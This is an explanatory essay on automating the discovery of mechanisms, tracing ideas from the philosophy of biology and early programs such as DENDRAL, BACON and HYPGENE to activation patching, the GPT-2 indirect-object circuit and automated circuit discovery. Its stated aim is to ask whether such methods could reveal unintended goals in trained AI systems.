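# Automating the discovery of mechanisms in neural networks, and whether it can reveal goals nobody thought of

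## What does a researcher do when looking for a mechanism?

Automated mechanism discovery is the use of computer programs to find out how a system produces its behavior: what its parts are, what each one does and how they work together. Biologists, psychologists and engineers have long done this by hand. From the 1960s on, computer scientists wrote programs that did some of this work, and in the 2020s researchers began applying such programs to artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's AI models. Engineers fix a network's general layout, and an automatic training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the network's inner workings, people have to discover afterwards what those numbers do together, much as they discover what goes on in a cell.

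Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take that comparison quite literally. They argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should investigate them the way they investigate organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this, and it made sense only after researchers found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and written words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks this way, aim to find such explanations before the behavior surprises anyone. Their most ambitious hope is that looking inside a trained system might reveal a goal that nobody intended, perhaps even one that nobody had thought of.

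### Parts, tasks and the assumption behind them

In one of the most cited definitions, from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a mechanism is a set of entities (parts) and activities (what the parts do), organized so that they regularly bring about a change from some starting condition to some finishing condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, the parts include the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are releasing, diffusing and binding, and the phenomenon is a change of voltage in the receiving cell. Organization matters because the molecules can diffuse across only if the cells lie close together.

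A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between its stages. If a diagram runs A → B → C and nobody can name the activity behind the second arrow, the description is incomplete, and Machamer and colleagues call it a sketch. A schema, in their terms, is an abstract description that a scientist can fill in with known parts. How far down a description must go depends on the field. Molecular biologists, for example, usually stop at molecules and ions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers of this school have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, but that matters little here.

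*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two heuristics for finding a mechanism's parts, which often help but sometimes mislead. Decomposition divides a system into candidate parts, or its overall task into candidate subtasks. Localization then finds which parts carry out which subtasks. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates both with the history of language research. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area of the frontal cortex. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Broca's simple guess was still a useful start, because the way a simple guess fails shows researchers how to revise it.

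A researcher can isolate the parts of a system and ask what each does, or guess how the system might do its job and then look for parts that do it that way. Starting from the parts usually means interfering with them, and Bechtel and Richardson repeat a warning about this from the psychologist R. L. Gregory. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio hum, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress humming. The experiment shows what the rest of the radio does without the resistor, which may differ from what the resistor contributes when the radio is working.

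Both heuristics assume that the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact only weakly with each other compared with the interactions within each part. The term goes back to Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room even out within hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building.

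Near-decomposability, when it holds, makes a search far shorter. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar working blindly would have to try about half of them, which is fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. Most of what follows about automation depends on whether a researcher can similarly tell that one part of a neural network's mechanism is right before working out the rest.

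A system may not decompose into parts with separate functions. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains good explanations that violate both the decomposition and localization heuristics. Bechtel answered an earlier version of this worry by pointing to the macaque visual system, in which researchers had mapped 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. The regions still seem to do different jobs, such as processing color or movement, so heavy interaction between parts doesn't rule out decomposition. But nobody can know in advance how well a given system will decompose. Bechtel and Richardson say the only way to find out is to assume that it does and see how well the resulting account predicts the system's behavior.

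### Where the hypotheses come from

Someone still has to think of a candidate mechanism. *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden, 2002) draws three strategies for this from the history of biology. Its main case is protein synthesis, in which cells string amino acids together in a particular order. Biochemists and molecular biologists worked out the mechanism in the 1950s and 1960s, starting from opposite ends of the process.

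In schema instantiation, a researcher takes an abstract type of mechanism and fills its roles with particular parts. Biochemists had a schema for reactions that need energy, in which the reactants take up energy to form a high-energy intermediate, which then recombines into the product, with enzymes helping at each step. When they tried to fit protein synthesis into this schema, it accounted for the energy but had no role for anything that would put the amino acids in order. Molecular biologists had a different framework, sketched by James Watson in 1952, that ran from DNA through some unknown stage involving RNA to the finished protein.

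In forward and backward chaining, which work at a finer grain, the researcher reasons from a known stage of the mechanism to the stage that must come after or before it. Biochemists studying protein synthesis chained backward from the finished protein. Forming the strong bonds in a protein chain takes energy, so they reasoned that the step just before must involve a high-energy intermediate. Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland isolated one and were surprised to find RNA with it, which the biochemical schema did not include. Meanwhile, molecular biologists were chaining forward from the structure of DNA, and the two groups met at the RNA. Machamer and colleagues quote Zamecnik's comparison with two crews building a transcontinental railroad toward each other.

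Darden uses a different example to illustrate modular subassembly, which means stringing together types of component that biologists already know. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. This new module enlarged what she calls the hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses that a searcher can express and consider. Biologists could now propose mechanisms in which information flows back into the genes. Retroviruses turned out to use such a mechanism to copy themselves into a host's DNA. A 1988 proposal used the same enzyme to explain why some bacteria seemed to produce helpful mutations on demand, but later work found that the enzyme played no role there.

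Darden calls her strategies "advisory" and describes them as "compiled hindsight". She claims only that the scientists in question could have used them, not that they did. She also doesn't claim that the list is complete or that any of the strategies will help in a given case. This modesty is appropriate, because a strategy distilled from a success tends to look more powerful than it would have at the time.

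All three strategies generate hypotheses but don't test them. Watson's early idea about the RNA stage shows why testing matters. Adapting a suggestion by the physicist George Gamow, he proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes and that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. The proposal had parts and activities that could do the job, and it agreed with the evidence then available, but it was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so its holes could hardly account for the differences in their proteins.

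Some philosophers once separated having an idea from checking it much more sharply. Hans Reichenbach held that no logical rules could produce a "discovery machine" that would take over the creative work of a genius, and that logic could only assess a theory someone had already proposed. Bechtel and Richardson, like Darden, reject this view because they see discovery as a kind of problem solving with its own methods. If they are right, a computer should be able to carry out at least some of those methods.

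### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input.

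For each token position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds something back to it. The layers contain two kinds of component:

- Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" at the receiving position with "keys" at that position and the earlier ones. The strength of each match determines how much the head attends to each position, and the head then carries over "values", a transformed copy of what it finds there.
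- MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each position separately and transform what the stream holds there.

If *x* is the stream entering an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream leaving it is *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*). Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution and leave the other eleven unchanged. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 in all. Researchers can also choose parts other than heads. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies decomposition and localization to neural networks and warns that the single neuron, the most obvious unit, is often a poor choice because its role in the overall behavior is hard to see in isolation.

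The standard way to interfere with a component is activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. If nothing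 changes, researchers usually conclude that the information is elsewhere. They repeat this across layers, positions and pairs of sentences.

Patching lets a researcher test one component of a neural network at a time, which makes it the nearest equivalent to the click of Simon's safe. But as with the humming radio, seeing what changes when a component is altered doesn't establish what that component normally does. The researcher also has to choose how to corrupt the input and how to measure the effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

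### A circuit found by hand

Later work often returns to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small. They wanted to know how the model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by how far the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

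The aim was to find a circuit: a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for this one behavior. The circuit they arrived at has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and in outline it carries out a procedure that a person could follow:

1. Identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues do not use Darden's vocabulary, but her strategies fit what they did rather well. The procedure above decomposes the task and works as a schema with three roles to fill. They say they picked the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. It is hard to tell how much of the schema they had in mind at the outset, since researchers tidy up the order of their ideas when they write papers.

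The team worked backward from the output, first looking for heads that affect the logits directly. They devised path patching, a refinement of activation patching that replaces a head's contribution only along chosen routes through the network. The replacement came from a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. Patching three late heads sharply reduced the gap between "Mary" and "John". These heads attend mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this separately, the team passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team named these the Name Mover Heads. Two other heads push the output away from the correct answer, and the team could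 only speculate about why.

The researchers then worked back one stage to find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They used path patching into the Name Movers' queries and found four heads in the middle layers. When these four are patched, the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". These are the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), and their role is to remove the repeated name. They pass along both the name's identity and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more.

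One stage further back, some heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and so register the repetition. The team called them Duplicate Token Heads. Other heads attend from the second "John" to the word just after the first one. Here the team used modular subassembly, because interpretability researchers already knew of a component that does this, the induction head. It continues a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head raises the score of B. Researchers also knew that it depends on another head, which attends to the previous token, so the team looked for that head and found it. In this circuit, though, the induction heads' output marks where the first "John" stood instead of continuing a pattern.

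Then the team disabled all the Name Movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The behavior should have collapsed, but the gap between the names fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. This is the reverse of the radio problem, because removing a part that matters has almost no effect, so the experiment doesn't reliably show which parts matter.

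Wang and colleagues used three tests to judge the finished account. *F*(*M*) is the average gap between the names in the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) is the gap when only the circuit *C* runs normally.

A circuit is faithful if *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. But a cruder circuit, without the backup heads and the two contrary ones, did about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a model contains two complete copies of the same mechanism and needs only one, an investigator who finds one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score despite missing the other.

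Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the experimenter disables the same heads in both, so that |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to check them all. The difference looked small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search that built up *K* one head at a time, choosing each to increase the difference. The search found sets where the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap.

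Minimality, the requirement that every head in the circuit make some difference, it passed, though some heads contribute as little as 1%.

The researchers also tested a prediction of this account. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. A larger gap is that they did not intervene on the MLP layers when tracing the circuit. Disabling any one of these layers after the first did little damage, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed the behavior, so those layers do something that the circuit leaves out.

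The sentence about Mary and John has since become a standard benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) still used it. Newer models have also been trained on the literature about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit, which gets the main classes of heads right but credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

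### From mechanisms to goals

Having a goal involves much more than completing a sentence. A goal hypothesis is a claim about what a trained system is aiming for, and the system's behavior in training often cannot show whether the claim is true. For example, a cleaning robot might be trained in rooms where the charging dock is always under the window. "Go to the dock" and "go to the brightest spot" predict the same movements in all of those rooms. Their predictions differ only when somebody moves the dock or draws the curtains.

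An investigator will think of doing that only with both hypotheses in mind. An unconceived alternative is a hypothesis that fits the evidence but that no investigator has thought of. For example, there may also have been a radiator under each window, and the robot may be heading for warmth. An investigator who has considered only the dock and the light may run a careful experiment to distinguish them and become confident in the wrong answer. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, has argued that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. The biochemists' schema with no slot for RNA was a mild case, because Zamecnik's group, as he later recalled, had known for years that the nucleic acids must be involved somehow. They were also lucky that the RNA turned up in what they had isolated, even though their schema had no place for it.

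In the work on GPT-2 small, people chose the behavior to study and a procedure that would explain it. They decided to treat attention heads as the parts and to use a sentence with three unrelated names as the comparison. They guessed what each head did, named it and devised the tests, while the computer ran the network as instructed. Which of these steps can a machine take over, and how much must people still specify before it starts to search?

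## How did the first discovery programs search for hypotheses?

Thinking of a hypothesis seems like the hardest step to automate. Karl Popper shared Reichenbach's view that logic has no part in it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Popper left the question of how an idea comes to someone to psychologists. William Whewell had similarly written in 1840 that every discovery starts from a "happy thought", and that nobody can write down rules for having one.

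Bruce Buchanan trained as a philosopher of science when Popper's view dominated the field, and later built discovery programs. Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, quotes his reply to that view. Philosophers had wanted a method that would produce true hypotheses, but Buchanan settled for methods that construct plausible ones and efficient rules of thumb for culling them.

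On this view, discovery is a kind of search. The searcher starts from an initial state, such as a chemical formula and some measurements, and applies operators, which are the permitted moves from one state to another. The problem space is every state those moves can reach, as the problem space of chess is every possible arrangement of pieces on the board. Heuristics direct the search toward promising regions but don't guarantee success. Popper's objection is much weaker against this view, because nobody is promising a procedure that leads to the truth. But somebody still has to define the space before the search can start, and in real science the space is often ill defined, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

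### Listing every candidate

Work on DENDRAL, a program for finding the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how many there are of each mass. A chemist may learn from this and other evidence which atoms a molecule contains, but not how they are connected.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote the program's central algorithm. It could generate every possible structure for a given formula, without repeats, which Darden and Cook, who both worked for a time in Lederberg's laboratory, describe as a complete scan. For example, the nine atoms in C₂H₆O can fit together in exactly two ways, because carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. In ethanol the oxygen is at one end, and in dimethyl ether it is between the two carbons. Ethanol tends to break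 between its carbons and leave a fragment of mass 31, so a strong peak at 31 suggests ethanol. Adding two carbons and four hydrogens to the formula raises the number of possible structures to seven, and the number soon becomes unmanageable for larger molecules.

DENDRAL therefore began with a planning stage that used the spectrum and the rules of chemistry to exclude whole families of structures. A generator then listed the remaining candidates, and a testing stage discarded those that fitted the data badly. Many of the rules came from the chemist Carl Djerassi. If the formula was right and none of the rules was mistaken, the true structure had to be among the candidates. Few later programs had such a strong guarantee. But one bad rule could exclude the true structure before the generator reached it.

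Extracting such rules from experts was slow, so the team wrote a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to find them. Given a set of molecules with known structures and their spectra, it searched for rules linking features of a structure to the way the molecule breaks up. DENDRAL could then use those rules on new molecules. Each of DENDRAL's hypotheses was about a single molecule, while Meta-DENDRAL's were generalizations about how molecules behave in the instrument.

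MECHEM, which Raul Valdes-Perez developed in the 1990s, came closer to looking for mechanisms. Its hypotheses were reaction pathways, the series of steps by which starting materials turn into intermediate substances and then into a final product. MECHEM searched the possible pathways systematically, using the data a chemist would ordinarily have and some constraints on which pathways were acceptable. Darden reports that it found pathways chemists had missed. Presumably those chemists had all the concepts needed to describe the missing pathways but hadn't searched the possibilities as thoroughly.

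### Finding laws in columns of numbers

Chemists know in advance what a molecule is made of, but the BACON programs were built for researchers who have only a table of measurements and no list of building blocks. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon, the source of the faulty safe example, developed the programs from the late 1970s on and named them after Francis Bacon. BACON looked for laws, which describe how quantities vary together, so its output did not mention parts or activities.

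There was already a precedent. In 1974 Gerwin had described a program that found functions of one variable in noisy data. It guessed one component of the function from the overall pattern, subtracted that component, and then looked for a pattern in what remained. BACON kept the idea of applying the same few rules again and again to their own results. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules for relating two numerical quantities:

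- If they rise together, define their ratio and examine its values.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product and examine its values.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, hypothesize that it always has that value.

These are enough to reach Kepler's third law of planetary motion. In the table below, *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun relative to Earth's, and *P* is the time it takes to complete an orbit, in years.

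| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program uses the first rule to define *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the second rule calls for their product, *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the second rule applies again, and multiplying them gives *D*³/*P*². This value is the same for all four planets, so the program uses the third rule to propose it as a law.

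BACON needed no special machinery for cubes and squares, because it treated each quantity it defined like those in the original table. It did need a way to choose among moves. For example, *D*²/*P* also rises with *D*, but dividing one by the other only leads back to *D*/*P*. BACON accepted a quantity as constant even if its values varied slightly. In the idealized data that Langley and Zytkow use for falling bodies, the values of one such quantity ranged from 9.75 to 9.83.

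The search for Kepler's law is short partly because the table starts with only two columns, distance and period. Someone had already chosen these and left out a planet's color, brightness and number of moons.

A later version, BACON.4, could deal with several variables and could even add a column of its own. One of its tests was Joseph Black's law of heat, which predicts the final temperature when an experimenter puts two substances together:

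(*c*₁*M*₁ + *c*₂*M*₂)*T*f = *c*₁*M*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*M*₂*T*₂

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the masses, *T*₁ and *T*₂ the starting temperatures and *T*f the final temperature. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the specific heats, which reflect how much heat it takes to warm a given mass of each substance.

BACON began with water in both containers and varied only *T*₂. The final temperature followed a straight line, *T*f = *aT*₂ + *b*. BACON then repeated the experiment at other values of *T*₁ and looked for laws governing the slope *a* and the intercept *b*. The slope did not change, while the intercept was proportional to *T*₁. BACON varied the two masses in the same way, one after the other, and each time looked for laws governing the coefficients of the laws it had already found.

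The substances were harder to handle, because "mercury" and "alcohol" are names, and a program can't multiply a mass by a name. BACON therefore postulated a number for each substance, which Langley and Zytkow call an intrinsic property. It kept water in the first container, varied the substance in the second, and copied each one's number from a coefficient in the law it had found. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that this step is circular, since the number matches that coefficient by definition. But two other coefficients also varied in line with these numbers, which the definition didn't guarantee. The same numbers were still useful when mercury replaced water in the first container. With water set at 1, they were 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury, and physicists would recognize them as specific heats.

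Darden considers this the most creative of BACON's abilities. It relies on an assumption the programmers built in, that things behave in a certain way together because of properties each has on its own. This assumption is closely related to the one behind decomposition and could fail for similar reasons.

BACON was much worse at establishing where a law stops holding. Black's law breaks down when one of the substances freezes or boils. BACON could not represent such a limit, but Jan Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, could. Once it had a law, it tested values further and further outside the original range, doubling the step each time until the law failed. Then it repeatedly halved the gap between the last success and the first failure. With 5 kilograms of mercury and 0.1 kilograms of water at 30 degrees, it found that the law held when the mercury started anywhere between −18 and 142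 degrees. It could then look for a law governing the limits themselves, using BACON's method for slopes and intercepts.

### Starting from a failed prediction

BACON ran through a fixed grid of experiments and never changed its plan because of a result. Working scientists change their plans all the time, especially when a result surprises them. Kulkarni and Simon used the laboratory notebooks of the biochemist Hans Krebs to build KEKADA (1988), a program that modeled the reasoning behind some of his discoveries, with a focus on how he responded to surprising results. Darden credits it with making serendipity less mysterious. A result is surprising only if it conflicts with an expectation, so a program of this kind has to make predictions before it can make discoveries. Thomas Kuhn likewise argued that scientists are better able to recognize that something has gone wrong when they know more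 precisely what should happen.

Karp (1993), in *Design Methods for Scientific Hypothesis Formation and Their Application to Molecular Biology*, describes two programs: GENSIM, which predicted the outcome of an experiment, and HYPGENE, which proposed hypotheses when the prediction was wrong. Both dealt with the genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make tryptophan, a nutrient it needs for growth. When tryptophan is plentiful, it attaches to a repressor protein. The repressor can then bind to a stretch of DNA called the operator, where it stops the cell from transcribing the genes (copying them into RNA). Charles Yanofsky and his colleagues studied this system for about 15 years and eventually found another control mechanism, attenuation. Karp reconstructed the problems they had faced.

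GENSIM contained a library of biological objects and a list of reactions. Each reaction had preconditions, which specified when it could occur, and effects, which specified what it produced. GENSIM started from the objects present in an experiment, carried out every reaction whose preconditions they met, added the products, and repeated the process. A person then had to compare the predicted outcome *P* with the observed outcome *O*. The error was (*P* − *O*) ∪ (*O* − *P*), which contains everything predicted but not observed and everything observed but not predicted. HYPGENE's goal was to eliminate this error.

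Karp illustrates the method with an experiment that Hiraga reported in 1969, on mutant bacteria whose tryptophan genes no longer responded to tryptophan:

1. GENSIM predicted that the repressor would bind to the operator. In the mutants it did not, so HYPGENE's goal was to remove the bound pair from the prediction.
2. GENSIM had kept a record of how it reached each prediction. From this HYPGENE identified the reaction that had produced the pair.
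3. One precondition of that reaction was that the operator must not carry a mutation that prevents binding. HYPGENE postulated such a mutation, which stopped the reaction and made the prediction agree with the observation.

A single goal often allowed several remedies. HYPGENE searched through all of them, starting with those that changed the least, and used the error to help direct the search. Karp contrasts this with programs such as BACON and KEKADA, whose generators, in his view, combined their building blocks blindly and only then tested the results. He expected HYPGENE's approach to be more efficient, which is plausible, but he doesn't present this as a measured result.

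In its trials HYPGENE found most of the solutions that the biologists had found, but a second case shows how much it left out. In 1973 Jackson and Yanofsky deleted a piece of DNA near the tryptophan genes that, according to their theory, had no function. The cells should have transcribed the genes at the same rate, but the rate rose significantly. Two possible explanations were that the bacteria contained several copies of the genes, not one as the experimenters had assumed, or that the deleted piece had been holding transcription back. The first explanation changes only the assumptions about what was in the test tube, while the second, as Karp represents it, changes the theory.

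The abstract of *Artificial intelligence methods for theory representation and hypothesis formation* describes HYPGENE as proposing changes of both kinds. Karp's framework allowed for both, but as of 1993 the program could revise only the starting conditions, by supposing that an object of a known type was present or missing. It could not add a new kind of reaction to GENSIM's list, although the historical research program had ended with the discovery of a new mechanism.

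Darden and her colleagues designed TRANSGENE, a genetics program, to revise the theory itself. Its design was otherwise much like Karp's. A simulator made predictions, and another component compared them with data to detect anomalies. The program then located the module of the theory that was probably at fault and redesigned it. Much of the work was putting the theory into a form that allowed this. An early attempt represented genes and chromosomes as parts and wholes, but Darden found it much more fruitful to represent what each step of a genetic process does.

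When Darden spent several months in Lederberg's laboratory in 1994, the group was testing the idea that genes mutate more often while a cell is transcribing them. An experiment with a chemical that causes mutations found no difference between transcribed and untranscribed genes. Darden and Cook describe how the group then wrote out the assumed process in more detail and asked what might have gone wrong at each step, which is essentially what TRANSGENE and HYPGENE did. But Lederberg, who had written DENDRAL's exhaustive algorithm, remarked that expanding the model was "too case specific to lend itself to exhaustive enumeration". The group could try to list all the ways a step might fail, but they had nothing like the rules of chemical bonding to determine when the list was complete.

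Darden (2001), in *Discovering Mechanisms*, sketches a more general system for any kind of biological mechanism. It has a simulator, a library of mechanism schemas and components, and a discoverer that generates, evaluates and revises proposals. The library would supply the material for the two strategies Darden calls schema instantiation and modular subassembly. Revision would take a proposal from how the mechanism could possibly work, to how it plausibly works, to how it actually works. This was a design, not a finished program, and its proposals would depend heavily on what people put into the library. A library compiled in 1969 would have lacked reverse transcriptase, so the discoverer could not have assembled the mechanism of a retrovirus.

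### Who supplied the vocabulary?

Carl Hempel made this into a general objection in 1985. He argued that a computer cannot devise new concepts because it is limited to those its programming language already contains. The historical examples made this worry more pressing because the programmers already knew the answers. Darden acknowledges that a program may find the answer trivially or be unable to find it at all, depending on how the programmer represents the historical case.

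STAHL, another program from Simon's group, shows how much can depend on the representation. It took descriptions of chemical reactions and worked out what each substance was made of. If *x* and *y* react to form *z*, then *z* consists of *x* and *y*. In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai describes a case where the input followed the eighteenth-century phlogiston account of burning, with charcoal and air yielding phlogiston, ash and air. STAHL inferred that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. When the input described the reactions in terms of oxygen, STAHL produced the compositions that chemists accept today. The theory was already in the descriptions, and STAHL only derived what followed from them. This could still expose a problem with the vocabulary, though the program had no way to replace it. From phlogiston-style descriptions of some of Joseph Priestley's experiments,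 STAHL derived the absurd result that mercury is a component of mercury.

Donald Gillies also objected that the programs of Simon's group had only recovered known laws, which he did not count as discovery. He contrasted them with programs such as DENDRAL, which worked on problems whose answers nobody yet had. Alai argues that postulating intrinsic properties, as BACON does, is like explaining why opium makes people sleep by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power. When a version of BACON arrived at the atomic weights of various elements, it had found only numbers, and a reader already had to know atomic theory to recognize them as weights of atoms.

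The comparison with opium fits the step where BACON copied its numbers from a single coefficient, but not the later steps, where the same numbers also fitted other coefficients and remained useful with a different substance in the first container. If a chemist could measure a sleep-inducing power in one experiment and use it to predict the result of another, it would be a respectable scientific quantity. But Alai is right that BACON had no account of what specific heat is or why substances differ in it. BACON had found that each substance makes a characteristic contribution, but not the mechanism inside the substance that produces it.

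Hempel's objection also needs qualifying, because a program can build concepts that nobody gave it explicitly. Douglas Lenat's AM, a program for mathematics, started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. By specializing, generalizing and combining them, it arrived at multiplication and prime numbers. Hempel might have answered that prime numbers were implicit in the starting concepts and the rules for combining them. That seems correct, but people also make many of their new concepts out of old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies instead that computational methods have since led to new peer-reviewed results in astronomy, cancer research and ecology. This answers Gillies better than it answers Hempel, because a new result doesn't have to contain a new concept.

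Even with a fixed vocabulary, these programs had a great deal to discover. Darden cites cognitive science research showing that people tend to settle on one hypothesis before systematically considering the alternatives. A program that searches the whole space of hypotheses avoids this weakness, which is how MECHEM could find pathways that experts had overlooked. The table shows what each program could have proposed, given what its makers put into it.

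| Program | Could have proposed | Could not have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Any structure for the given atoms that its rules allowed | A structure that one of its rules wrongly excluded |
| Meta-DENDRAL | A new rule about how molecules break up | A rule about features missing from its descriptions of molecules |
| BACON | A law built from the supplied variables, including a hidden numerical property | The mechanism that makes the law hold |
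| KEKADA | A response to a result that violated its expectations | A response to an oddity about which it had no expectation |
| MECHEM | Any pathway that met its constraints, including ones chemists had missed | A pathway that broke a mistaken constraint |
| HYPGENE | A change in what was present at the start of an experiment | A new kind of reaction |
| TRANSGENE | A redesigned module of a genetic theory | A fault in something that the simulator did not represent |

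The chemists who missed MECHEM's pathways could have found them with more time or a more methodical search. HYPGENE, however, already searched its space of hypotheses exhaustively, so running it for longer would not have led it to propose a new kind of reaction unless someone had first enlarged that space.

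## How does an algorithm find the parts of a network behind a behavior?

An algorithm that looks for a circuit also searches a space of hypotheses that people have defined. Each hypothesis is that a particular set of connections between components accounts for some behavior on its own. Wang and colleagues searched such a space by hand when they studied the sentence about Mary and John. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed that study and several like it, and found that researchers had followed much the same routine each time. The paper automated the most laborious step, the long series of patching experiments that shows which connections a model doesn't need for the behavior.

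### Before the search starts

The other steps stayed with people. One of the test cases was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. To look for the circuit behind this, a researcher has to supply:

- the behavior itself, which here is naming a later year;
- prompts that elicit it, such as similar sentences about other events and years;
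- contrasting prompts of the same form that don't elicit it, in this case sentences whose first year ends in 01, so that the model has no reason to avoid low numbers;
- a score for how strongly the model shows the behavior, here the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the rest;
- a graph of the model's components and the connections between them.

In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, the nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. Every component reads what all the earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so there is an edge from each component to every later one. A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, which triples the number of edges into it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the total at 32,491 edges. An experimenter can patch each edge separately.

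All of these choices affect the answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, researchers had found one attention head that does two jobs at two positions in the text. Conmy's team searched the same model using a graph that gave each head a single node, so their result could not separate the two jobs.

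For some behaviors, even the score is hard to choose. A model shows anchoring when its estimate shifts toward a number mentioned earlier, and there is no obvious pair of right and wrong answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a score and checks that it tracks the behavior before searching for a circuit.

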